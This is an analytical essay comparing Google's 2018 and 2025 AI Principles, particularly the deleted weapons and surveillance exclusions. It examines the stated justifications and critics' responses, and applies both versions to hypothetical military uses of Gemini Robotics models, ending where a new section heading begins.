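# Google's February 2025 revision of its AI principles and what it means for robotics

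## What did Google promise in 2018, and what did it remove in 2025?

Google's AI Principles are the company's public statement of how it will develop and use artificial intelligence. Google published them in June 2018. When it rewrote them on 4 February 2025, it removed a list of four kinds of application it had said it would not pursue, including weapons and some forms of surveillance.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, then a senior vice president, announced the new version. Google DeepMind builds Google's Gemini models and its models for robots. The AI Principles are company policy, not a law or a contract. Google writes and applies them, and it can change them without anyone else's approval. Their exact wording therefore matters, because it is most of the evidence outsiders have.

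### Earlier promises and Project Maven

The earliest promise covered only DeepMind, the AI start-up Hassabis co-founded, which Google bought in 2014. Hassabis said in an interview the next year that the terms of the sale ruled out military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck's Washington Post report on the 2025 rewrite. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), by former Google DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner, quotes Hassabis in slightly different terms: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Both accounts rely on Hassabis's word and neither quotes the sale agreement, so they are good evidence of what DeepMind's founders believed they had obtained, but much weaker evidence of Google's legal obligations.

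The AI Principles grew out of a later dispute over Google's work for the Pentagon. Under a contract called Project Maven, Google's computer vision algorithms (software that recognises objects in images) analysed drone footage. Thousands of employees signed an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which included the line "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Google chose not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 Pichai published the AI Principles. Accounts of Maven's purpose differ. Tiku and De Vynck mention only the analysis of footage, while *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report published by Fortune, describes research into helping weapons systems identify targets.

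Also in 2018, Turner writes, DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the making, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, both signed. The pledge was separate from the AI Principles, so the 2025 revision did not withdraw it.

### The 2018 exclusions

In the June 2018 post Google first set out seven objectives. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go to uses that accord with the principles. Then came a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", with four entries:

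1. Technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where Google saw a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and it would add safety constraints.
2. Weapons, or other technologies, whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury.
3. Surveillance technologies, whether they collect information or make use of it, that break "internationally accepted norms".
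4. Technologies with a purpose that goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The first entry was weaker than it looks because it let Google go ahead with a risky technology whenever Google judged the benefits large enough. "Overall harm" therefore meant harm that, in Google's judgment, outweighed the benefits.

The weapons entry had no such exception, so no amount of benefit could justify a project that fell under it. The entry named both a technology's purpose, which is what its makers built it for, and its implementation, which is what someone does with it. It therefore covered systems built to injure people and, on a natural reading, systems built for something else but used mainly to injure people. The word "principal" narrowed the entry. Google could sell translation software to an army without breaking its promise, because the software's principal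 purpose hurts nobody.

Google's post did not define "principal purpose" or "directly facilitate", which left room to argue over whether the principles ruled out work like Project Maven. One could argue that the software's principal purpose was to recognise objects if it only sorted drone footage. But if the aim was to identify targets better, as in the AFP account, it is hard to see how the work did not directly facilitate injury.

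The third entry ruled out only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, though news reports often shortened it to a promise not to do surveillance. Google did not specify the norms or who would settle disagreements about them, so a government customer could argue that its programme was legal at home and that other states ran similar ones. The fourth entry had a similar gap because it depended on a technology's purpose, and so did not clearly cover a product made for a lawful purpose that a customer used unlawfully.

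Google's own staff ran the entire review process and decided what the exclusions meant in practice. According to Google's *AI Principles review process*, any team could ask for advice. The reviewers then weighed the scale of the likely benefits and harms, consulted internal experts on privacy, security and fairness, and applied precedents from earlier reviews. They could decide against pursuing an application, and a council of senior executives made the decisions that might affect several products.

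The exclusions also allowed some military work. In the same post, Google wrote that it would continue to work with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and that it would "actively look for more ways" to help them. Google based the exclusions on how the technology would be used rather than who the customer was, so it could in principle supply an air force with search-and-rescue software but would not build a weapon for anyone.

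Google kept this wording for more than six years.

### The two texts compared

Google's 2025 *AI Principles* lists eleven short commitments under three headings, which Hassabis and Manyika call tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The words "weapon" and "surveillance" do not appear. Hassabis and Manyika made some further commitments in the announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*. The comparison has to include the announcement because one part of the 2018 text now remains only there.

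| Subject | 2018 | 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Excluded if injury is the principal purpose or implementation | No mention | Deleted |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates internationally accepted norms | No mention | Deleted |
| International law and human rights | Excluded if the purpose contravenes them | Oversight should align with them | Weaker |
| Benefits and risks | A test alongside the exclusions | The same test without the exclusions | Kept, with more resting on it |
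| Human control | "Direction and control" | "Oversight" | Arguably weaker |
| General-purpose or bespoke | A factor in the principles | A factor in the announcement only | Moved |
| Closeness to a harmful use | A factor in the principles | No mention | Deleted |
| Intellectual property | No mention | A commitment to respect it | New |

The balancing test requires that a project's benefits substantially outweigh its potential risks. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published the same month as the revision, places the test at the core of the new principles. The test is not a new replacement for the exclusions, because the first of the 2018 objectives already included it in nearly the same words, and the overall-harm exclusion repeated the idea.

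Both versions of the principles weigh benefits against harms, but the 2018 version also ruled out weapons that passed this test. Under the 2025 version, no clause rules out a lawful weapon if Google judges that it would do substantially more good than harm. Google gives no method for the weighing and does not specify whose benefits count. That may hardly matter for a photo app, but it matters a great deal for a weapon, because the injury that one side counts as harm is what the other side is paying for. Google also lists the test under bold innovation, not under responsible development.

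The 2025 revision replaced a prohibition on contravening international law with an aim to align with it. Google now commits to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" meant to align with the user's goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis and Manyika were firmer in the announcement, writing that Google's research and applications would "stay consistent with" those principles. A flagrantly unlawful project would still conflict with that statement. But international law permits many weapons, so a promise to respect it cannot replace the deleted weapons exclusion.

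The change on human control is harder to judge. In 2018 Google wrote that its AI would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control". The 2025 principles refer to appropriate human "oversight" instead. Direction suggests that a person decides what the system does, whereas oversight can mean that a person watches and can step in. Google explained neither term, and "appropriate" qualifies both, so the practical difference may be small.

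In 2018 Google listed four factors for judging the likely uses of a technology. One was whether Google was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer, or developing custom solutions. Another was whether the technology was unique or generally available. Hassabis and Manyika merged the two in the 2025 announcement, writing that Google would take into account whether its engagements need "bespoke research and development" or rely on widely available technology. They did not specify which answer counts in a project's favour. Presumably bespoke work calls for more scrutiny, because Google is more deeply involved in the result. If so, selling an off-the-shelf model to an armed force would be easier to approve than building a custom one.

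Google removed another of the four factors altogether. It had promised to consider "how closely the solution is related to or adaptable to a harmful use", which is especially relevant to robots. The new commitment to mitigate "unintended or harmful outcomes" partly overlaps with that promise, but it is more about how Google designs and tests a system than whether Google should supply it.

Turner reports that in an interview after the rewrite, Hassabis claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner objects that this cannot be true, since Hassabis had announced their revision. The remark is defensible only if "principles" means the broad aims, such as weighing benefits against risks, keeping people involved and respecting international law. Google kept those aims in some form but removed its specific promises about weapons and surveillance.

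### How the deletion came to light

Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google was updating its AI Principles "to focus on three core tenets" amid global competition over AI, but they did not mention the deletion.

Reporters noticed the missing section by comparing the page with older copies. Bloomberg's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots, and TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* credits Bloomberg with spotting the change first. Tiku and De Vynck used an Internet Archive copy that showed all four exclusions still there on 30 January. A Google spokesperson declined to answer their specific questions about weapons and surveillance and referred them to the announcement. Google also referred Bloomberg, AFP and TechCrunch to it.

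Two weeks later, three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, complained in a letter to Pichai, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), that the announcement did not mention the exclusions. They quoted all four and wrote that the announcement came closest to the subject in a line about pursuing AI responsibly. This is a little unfair, because the paragraph on international law, benefits and bespoke work comes closer. Still, someone who had never seen the 2018 list could read the whole announcement without learning that it had existed.

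Google left the 2018 post online with the exclusions intact and added a one-line note above it, dated 4 February 2025, that refers readers to the updated principles.

### The principles since February 2025

The available copies show no change to the three principles since then. In December 2025, Google's web page *Our AI Principles* had the same three headings and eleven commitments, followed by a paragraph on governance. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies, recorded the balancing test and the oversight clause in identical words in September 2026. Its record, *Google AI Principles*, lists no change up to its last capture on 21 October 2026.

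Google reworded the governance paragraph at some point after December 2025. The later version, which ConductAtlas reproduces, describes a "multi-layered approach" to testing and monitoring models, from development through to after launch. It does not restore any of Google's earlier commitments to avoid certain applications.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its annual account of its AI safety work, appeared in February 2026. In the foreword, Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, writes that the AI Principles continue to guide the work and that Google updated them "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". She does not mention the deleted exclusions. The report also describes reviews before each launch. A forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and expert reviewers check that launches meet standards "guided by our AI Principles".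 Google therefore still reviews launches internally, but its principles no longer list applications that reviewers must reject.

Google also now describes the principles' authority in softer terms. In 2018 it called them "concrete standards that will actively govern" its research and product development. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), the blog post that accompanied the 2026 report, calls them "north star standards" that guide research, products and business decisions.

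## Why did Google say it made the change, and do the reasons hold up?

Hassabis and Manyika did not mention the deletion in their announcement or give a reason for it. They gave reasons for updating the principles in general, and readers had to work out whether any of these explained why Google had dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis said more in two interviews. Axios reported on one, which he gave at the AI Action Summit in Paris, in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* on 14 February 2025. TIME published the other on 27 April as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). Turner took the remark that "nothing's changed about our principles" from the TIME interview.

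The 2018 principles already allowed a good deal of military work, so wanting to help a democratic government does not by itself justify deleting the exclusions. Axios conflated military work in general with the excluded uses when it said the deleted section "prohibited military use".

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Hassabis and Manyika began the announcement by describing how AI had spread since Google published its first principles. They wrote that AI was a niche research topic then, and that by 2025 billions of people used it and countless organisations were building products on it.

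They did not explain why this called for dropping the exclusions. A possible argument is that a list of forbidden applications suits a company that builds each application itself, but a company that sells one model to a huge number of customers does not choose the applications and often does not know what they are, so it may be unable to keep a promise about them. The 2018 weapons entry arguably had this problem, because it covered a technology's "implementation" as well as its purpose. An army that bought an ordinary Gemini subscription and used it mainly to pick targets might have put Google in breach of its own principles.

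That would justify narrowing the entry. Google could have dropped the word "implementation" and kept a promise not to build weapons itself, which does not depend on what customers do. In 2018 it had already written, just above the exclusions, that "many technologies have multiple uses", and it published the exclusions anyway. Hassabis and Manyika also noted that Google's product policies and terms of use still prohibit some customer uses, such as illegal ones. It is hard to see why Google can list forbidden uses for its customers but not for its own engineers.

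Hassabis himself has treated AI's versatility as a reason for caution. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that he asked in the same Paris interview how to stop bad actors "repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends".

### The spread of capable models

Hassabis told Axios that Chinese, Western, open-source and proprietary models were all available by then, and that much of the technology was "commoditized". He gave Perrigo two examples of open models, DeepSeek from a Chinese company and Llama from Meta. He said they were perhaps not quite as good as the best proprietary models but still "pretty good", and that anyone can use an open model for anything.

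Google's refusal to sell an army a model prevents very little if the army can download a similar one the same day. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Anduril, Northrop Grumman and Palantir stepped in while Google stayed out of military AI, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI removed restrictions of their own in 2024.

I think the argument is fair for off-the-shelf models.

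The argument is weaker for anything a customer cannot get elsewhere, and Hassabis told Perrigo that Google's custom work would concentrate on things it is "uniquely suited to". A custom weapon designed by Google's engineers is not a commodity, so the existence of Llama gives Google no reason to drop a promise not to build one. The argument also weakens the case for helping armed forces, because they lose little when Google refuses to supply them if its models are easy to replace.

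Rivals' behaviour is also a poor guide because following it could lead to the "race to the bottom" that Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) warned of. If companies accept the availability argument, each one that drops a restriction because its competitors have makes it easier for the next to do the same.

### Shared international standards

Hassabis and Manyika also pointed to frameworks for safe AI from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies. They wrote that organisations could increasingly look to these common standards, and Google had based its own progress report on the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

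A common standard could replace a company's private list if it covered the same things. NIST's framework does not, because it is a method for finding, measuring and managing risks, and it leaves each organisation to decide which products to make. Even DeepLearning.AI's article, which supports the revision, concedes that "no widely accepted global framework governs uses of AI in combat".

Ten days after the announcement, Hassabis told Axios that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué, which critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. Hassabis did not contradict himself, because he was talking mainly about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a broad range of tasks better than people), while the announcement was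 about everyday risk management. But if governments are unlikely to agree on binding limits soon, a company's own limits matter more, so this reason, if anything, counts against the deletion.

### Democracies in a global competition

The announcement described a global competition for AI leadership in "an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Hassabis told Axios that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to.

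Much of this help was already possible under the 2018 principles. Turner calls the argument a false dichotomy. Even if democracies will lose to authoritarian states unless they adopt military AI, including autonomous weapons, Google did not have to either refuse the Pentagon or give it everything it asked for. It could decide which uses to supply and write those limits into its contracts.

Supporters of military work have made a more direct case than Google did. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team and later DeepLearning.AI, told an audience of mostly veterans that he was "very glad" about the change, according to Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is ‘very glad’ Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. The Maven protests had baffled him. He asked how an American company could "refuse to help our own service people" when soldiers were willing to shed blood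 for the country. He also argued that keeping up with China is the key to American AI safety, and that AI drones would transform the battlefield. DeepLearning.AI's article makes a similar case in calmer terms, arguing that democracies have a right to defend themselves, that their citizens owe support to the people who do the fighting, and that refusing to engage with military AI "doesn't make the risks go away".

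This argument does apply to the weapons exclusion. Recruitment software does little to protect a soldier under attack from drones, and if it is right for a democracy to have weapons that would, someone has to build them. A company that refuses may avoid involvement without making anyone safer.

The argument still does not justify what Google deleted. Google could have allowed weapons work only for democratic governments, but it did not. The argument also does not apply to two of the other exclusions, because defending a democracy does not require surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms or technology whose purpose contravenes human rights. Hassabis and Manyika themselves listed respect for human rights among the values that democracies should bring to AI.

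Some critics reject the idea of a race altogether. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for human control over the use of force, warns that weapons without enough human control or accountability could set off a destabilising arms race and make wars easier to start. Hassabis raised a related worry when he told Axios that AI rules have to be international because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". The two sides disagree about what one company's refusal achieves, and neither offers much evidence. If it slows the race or strengthens the case for a treaty, the exclusion was worth keeping, but if it only changes who supplies the weapons, Ng has the better argument.

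### Defence against cyber and biological attacks

Hassabis gave his most concrete reason when he told Axios that Google could help defend against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, and that research might push defensive capabilities ahead of offensive ones. In April he called this work "a moral duty" because, he said, Google was the best in the world at it.

This is a persuasive account of what Google should do but a weak reason for the deletion. The 2018 principles already named cybersecurity among the kinds of military work that Google would continue, and software that detects a new pathogen or repairs a flaw in a hospital's network does not have injury as its principal purpose.

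The exclusions might have led a cautious reviewer to turn down valuable defensive work, because a tool that finds software flaws for engineers to fix will also find them for an attacker. Hassabis did not make this argument, though, and Google could have solved the problem by adding a sentence saying that the exclusions did not cover defensive research.

### Did Google's principles change?

Google's executives also had to defend the revision to their own staff. HR Grapevine (2025) reported on 13 February that they faced more than 190 questions from employees at a company meeting, which Pichai joined from the Paris summit. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, told staff that "a lot has changed since 2018" and that having Google take part in conversations about geopolitics was good for society. HR Grapevine interpreted this as suggesting that strict prohibitions fit badly with nuanced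 geopolitical needs. If that is what he meant, Walker came closer to defending the deletion itself than Hassabis and Manyika had.

Hassabis played down the change. In February he told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" and that "we're the same people who we were yesterday". Outsiders cannot check a claim about intentions. In April, Perrigo asked him whether he had compromised on DeepMind's old ban on military use in order to build advanced AI. Hassabis said no. He said Google had "updated things recently", partly because the world had become more dangerous, but the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Anyone can check that claim about the principle by comparing the two published versions.

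Hassabis's description of the 2018 policy is true only of the part that survived, since the weapons exclusion had not depended on any such weighing.

Turner's main objection is that a balancing test is not a principle. He argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, and that nobody can violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it". This is slightly too strong, because Google would violate the balancing test if it approved a project whose risks it knew outweighed the benefits. But Google does the weighing itself, in private, so outsiders would rarely be able to tell. They could have recognised a Google missile guidance system as a breach of the 2018 text without seeing any internal papers.

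Hassabis has an answer to this, which Turner quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. He told Mallaby that it is "not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance", because people will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He was talking about DeepMind's failed attempt to negotiate binding safety arrangements with Google, not about the AI Principles, but the reasoning applies to them too. He had come to think it was better to earn trust inside Google and take part when a hard decision came up.

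This argument has some merit. Google wrote the 2018 exclusions before anyone had built a chatbot like Gemini, and the trouble with "implementation" shows how an exclusion's wording can become outdated. Google had also warned that the text might change when Pichai (2018) wrote, in *Google 的AI*, the Chinese version of the original announcement, that the company would adapt its approach as it learned. But the usual remedy for an exclusion that covers the wrong things is to revise it, and Google removed the exclusions instead.

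Hassabis's scepticism also counts against his own alternative. He told Mallaby that even a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", yet he had told Axios that Google had "the right committees" and the right senior people to think through difficult trade-offs. Turner replies that an executive involved in the decision faces the same pressure as a board, but with less transparency, and has shares, friendships and a self-image that depend on the company. Fixed rules are clumsy, but they are most useful when the people in charge are under pressure, because that is when their judgement is least reliable.

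### How employees and outside critics responded

The Alphabet Workers Union objected first to how Google had made the decision. Its president, the Google software engineer Parul Koul, complained in *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025) that Google had dropped the commitment "without input from its employees or the broader public". If she is right, Google did not meet the standard Pichai set in 2018, when he promised to engage with people inside and outside the company. The three senators who wrote to Pichai also raised the lack of consultation. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office, asked Google to answer seven questions by 7 March. They asked why Google had removed the limits, whether it was already developing anything that could count as a weapon, and whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before any project that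 conflicted with the 2018 principles.

Other critics focused on what Google might now build. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Love and colleagues that the deletion erased the work of many people at Google, and that the company would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". In Amnesty International's *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi listed products that the change would let Google sell, including mass surveillance systems, software that generates targets, and drones for semi-automated "signature strikes", which target people based on their pattern of behaviour rather than their known identity. Mitchell was making a prediction and Mahmoudi was describing what Google now allowed itself to do, but neither had evidence that Google was building such things.

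Human Rights Watch also argued that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for law if a leading company can suddenly abandon its own red lines. Amnesty called for binding regulation and urged Google to reverse the change. Human Rights Watch admitted that it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles, but employees had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project. The most practical loss may be that an engineer who dislikes a weapons project can no longer point to a sentence that rules it out, and has to win an argument about costs and benefits instead. The American privacy group EPIC also complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the new language was vague.

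Geoffrey Hinton's criticism carried particular weight because he is a Nobel laureate who used to work at Google. He resigned in 2023 so that he could warn about AI without considering Google's interests, as Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) recounts. In an April 2025 interview, which Turner also quotes, Hinton said he was "very disappointed", especially because he knew Google's co-founder Sergey Brin disliked military uses of AI.

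Hinton has since softened his general view of military AI. After years of calling for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, he told NBC News in June 2026 that the subject was "more complicated than I used to think" (Çıtak, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict*). His reason was that "Ukraine is surviving because of drones" (TechBriefly, 2026). This gives some support to Ng's side on whether democracies need such weapons, but it does not settle whether Google should have deleted all four exclusions to help supply them.

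### Was political pressure the motive?

Several critics speculated that Google had changed its principles to please the Trump administration. Hinton said he had no inside information but could imagine that Google feared ill-treatment by the administration if it refused to make weapons.

The circumstantial evidence is mostly about timing. Fortune pointed out that Google published the new principles only weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. No Tech for Apartheid's *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025), a statement from a workers' campaign against Google's military contracts, linked the revision to the company's retreat from its diversity programmes in the same week. It said that Fiona Cicconi, a senior Google executive, had told staff that the diversity decision was meant to protect government contracts from "risk". If this account is accurate, Google was thinking about its government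 customers that week, but Cicconi was explaining the diversity decision, not the revision of the AI principles.

Google's attitude also seems to have shifted earlier. In 2024, under the previous administration, it fired dozens of employees after protests against an Israeli military contract. Pichai told staff that "this is a business", according to Nusca (2025), in *Google's AI views evolve in an 'increasingly complex geopolitical landscape'*. Google's main competitors also loosened their military restrictions that year. Money is at least as plausible a motive as fear, since DeepLearning.AI's article describes military AI as a "massive business opportunity". Hassabis told Perrigo that working with governments helps Google work with other regulated industries, such as banking and health care.

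## What does the change permit for Google DeepMind's robots?

Neither version of the AI Principles mentions robots. The closest link is in the February 2025 announcement, where Google listed robotics among the fields in which "numerous organizations and governments" were developing AI. The same list included national security, health care, energy and transport. The passage describes what many organisations were doing, so it is not evidence that Google planned to build military robots.

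Five weeks later Google DeepMind launched Gemini Robotics, a family of AI models for controlling robots. When reporters asked about military use, Google stressed that it was building for general-purpose use and not for that market, according to Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs*. This answer describes Google's intentions in March 2025, but it does not stop Google from selling a general-purpose product to an army or entering the military market later. Google made a similar statement in 2018, "we are not developing AI for use in weapons", but backed it with the weapons exclusion, which it had deleted by the time it launched Gemini Robotics.

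### How the models work, and why they are hard to confine

Gemini Robotics uses two kinds of model. An embodied reasoning model takes in video, sound and instructions, plans the steps and calls on other software to carry them out. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into the numbers that drive the robot's motors. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, explains that if someone asks for an apple to be put in a bowl, the reasoning model breaks the job into locating, grasping and placing. The action model then moves the arm while the reasoning model checks whether each step has worked.

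The second generation came out in July 2026. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) that earlier versions controlled only a humanoid robot's upper body, while the new action model controls the whole body. When asked, a humanoid called Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on the bottom shelf. Robots of different types can also share a job. A smaller action model, On-Device 2, runs on the robot's own hardware without an internet connection. Engineers can adapt it to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

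These abilities are still modest. Parada concedes that the robots need to move faster, and the longest tasks last several minutes. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card (a short technical summary published with a model), the adapted model succeeded 75.6% of the time on one new robot and only 53.3% on another. An army could not rely on that in combat, but it might be good enough for a storeroom trial.

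The models are hard to confine to civilian use because their skills are general. Putting an object on a shelf takes much the same movements whether the object is a watering can or a mortar round. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the reasoning model can direct any vision-language-action model, including those not made by Google, and developers choose which of a robot's functions it may call. Hansen and Xu demonstrate this with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, which fetches a snack when the model calls its navigation and arm controls. A developer could connect the model to a very different machine in the same way, without help from Google's engineers.

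Google keeps some control by limiting access. Any developer can use the reasoning model through the Gemini API, which lets outside software call Google's models, but only selected partners and testers can use the action models. Google can therefore vet who receives On-Device 2, but it would have little ability to see what the model does once it is running offline on somebody's robot.

### Four cases under the old and new principles

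The four cases below are hypothetical, and the results are an interpretation of the published wording, not decisions by Google.

| Case | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| A general robot model in a military warehouse | Allowed | Allowed |
| A bomb-disposal robot | Allowed | Allowed |
| A patrol robot that identifies faces | Excluded if it violates accepted norms | Allowed if it passes the balancing test |
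| Software built to direct armed drones | Excluded | Allowed if it passes the balancing test |

The principal purpose of a warehouse robot that stacks crates for an army is to move goods, so the 2018 weapons exclusion would not have covered it. Google did not name logistics among the kinds of military work it said it would continue, but it gave those only as examples. Ammunition is a harder case, because loading shells into a gun during a battle would arguably "directly facilitate" injury, while putting them into storage is much less direct. Under the 2018 principles, a reviewer also had to consider how easily a customer could adapt the robot from storing shells to loading guns. The 2025 text does not require this, although a careful reviewer might still count the possibility as a risk.

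**Bomb disposal** is the easiest case, because the robot exists to prevent injury. In the 2018 principles, Google even promised to look for more ways to "keep service members and civilians safe". The one difficulty is that the arm that removes explosives can also place them. A single misuse would not have changed the robot's principal purpose, but if a unit had mainly used its robots to plant charges, that "implementation" would have made them weapons.

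**The patrol robot.** Much depends on whose faces the robot identifies. Checking the faces of consenting staff at the gate of a base is hard to object to under either text. Picking out protesters in a crowd would have been a strong candidate for exclusion in 2018, provided Google accepted that it broke international norms. Under the 2025 text, Google would weigh the benefits against the risks, with commitments to promote privacy and to align its oversight with human rights. A reviewer could still reject the project on those grounds. But while an employee who objected in 2018 would only have had to show that the surveillance broke accepted norms, one who objected now would have to show that the harm to the people being watched was too great compared with the benefits.

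The clearest change is to custom software that guides armed drones to their targets. The 2018 text excluded it regardless of the benefits. The exclusion covered all weapons, not only autonomous ones, so it applied even if a person approved every strike. Under the 2025 text, Google could build the software if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, the use was lawful and the human oversight was "appropriate". A project to defend a city against invasion might well pass. Google would also consider that the software was custom-made, but only as one factor.

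### Does the deletion matter only for bespoke work?

These results mostly support the idea that the 2018 principles already permitted general-purpose models. The answer for the warehouse and bomb-disposal robots is the same under both versions, and the answer changes most for software Google would build for a single military purpose. If an army bought access to the reasoning model and connected it to a drone without Google's help, Google could have argued even under the 2018 principles that the model's principal purpose was harmless.

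Google's 2018 exclusions could apply to general-purpose AI as well. Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI in the excluded areas, so helping a customer install a general model in a weapon would have broken that promise. The surveillance exclusion, unlike the weapons exclusion, did not contain the words "principal purpose". It applied to technologies that "gather or use information" for surveillance that broke accepted norms, which could more easily cover a general-purpose robot with a camera.

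General-purpose work on robots is also getting harder to distinguish from bespoke work. If a customer can adapt a model to a new machine in an afternoon with 200 examples, it may not need Google to do any bespoke work. The customer would adapt the model for military use itself, and Google would have sold it the same model as everyone else. I think the deletion matters most for bespoke weapons today. Even if Google had kept the 2018 exclusions, they would probably have covered fewer military uses as robot models improved, because they depended on who did the custom work.

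### Promises about autonomous weapons

Google DeepMind made its own promise on weapons before it built its robot models. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) agree that people should never hand "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, named Google DeepMind among the organisations that signed when it announced the pledge (2018). Hassabis and DeepMind's other founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*.

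The pledge is relevant here because Google DeepMind makes the robot models. Signatories promise not to build or "support" autonomous weapons, and knowingly supplying a model for one would be hard to reconcile with that promise. But the pledge covers only autonomous weapons, so it doesn't apply to drone software that waits for a person to approve each strike. It is also unclear whether Google DeepMind's signature commits the rest of Google, including the cloud division that sells the models to businesses and governments. The pledge has no monitoring or penalties, so a signatory that broke it would risk only its reputation and the trust of its staff.

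In a February 2025 interview with Axios, Hassabis said he had been on record as saying "I don't think we should have lethal autonomous weapons", then added that some countries were building them and "that's just a reality". As head of Google DeepMind, he was in a position to act on that opinion, but it was about what the world should do, and he did not promise that Google would refuse to supply such weapons.

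### What Google's terms forbid

Google's rules for customers are easier to enforce, but they don't bind Google itself. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids people to use its models to facilitate violence, to track or monitor others without their consent, or to use biometric data without legally required consent. It does not mention weapons or armed forces. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", which is close to the balancing test in its principles.

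The Gemini API terms require developers to follow this policy. The May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) also forbids attempts to bypass the models' safety features. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a trust and safety team enforces the rules. Automated systems scan for violations, staff review suspicious projects, and Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days for this purpose. Google can limit, suspend or close an account. This monitoring covers the API and Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, so it would not reach a robot running On-Device 2 offline.

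Google's separate policy for businesses that use its cloud platform forbids illegal activity, "including" violence that can cause death or injury. A military customer could argue that this doesn't cover killing an enemy soldier in war, which is often legal. Only the rules for Google's mapping service mention weapons, and they forbid customers from assisting only in uses that would, or probably would, break the law.

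The robot models come with extra conditions, which produce some odd results in the four cases. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the reasoning model's card, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. On a plain reading, this condition rules out the bomb-disposal robot, the most benign of the four, even though Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, calls the system "ideal for instructing robots through volatile, hazardous environments". The condition would also rule out armed drones, but only because they might malfunction.

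Google's guide for developers would also make it hard to use the patrol robot on a public street, let alone to identify anyone with it. Google requires users who collect personal data to keep identifiable people away from the robot unless those people have been told that Google may receive their data and have agreed to this. It also asks for techniques such as face blurring. These ordinary terms are stricter here than either version of Google's AI principles, although the condition mainly concerns data sent to Google.

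Google can agree to different terms with particular customers. It normally limits preview products to testing unless it gives written permission, but its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* already exempts the robot reasoning model from that limit on Google's enterprise platform. The same document refers to separate agreements with partners that resell Google's cloud in the public sector. A large military customer's contract therefore matters more than the public terms, as with Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.

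### The robot makers' promise

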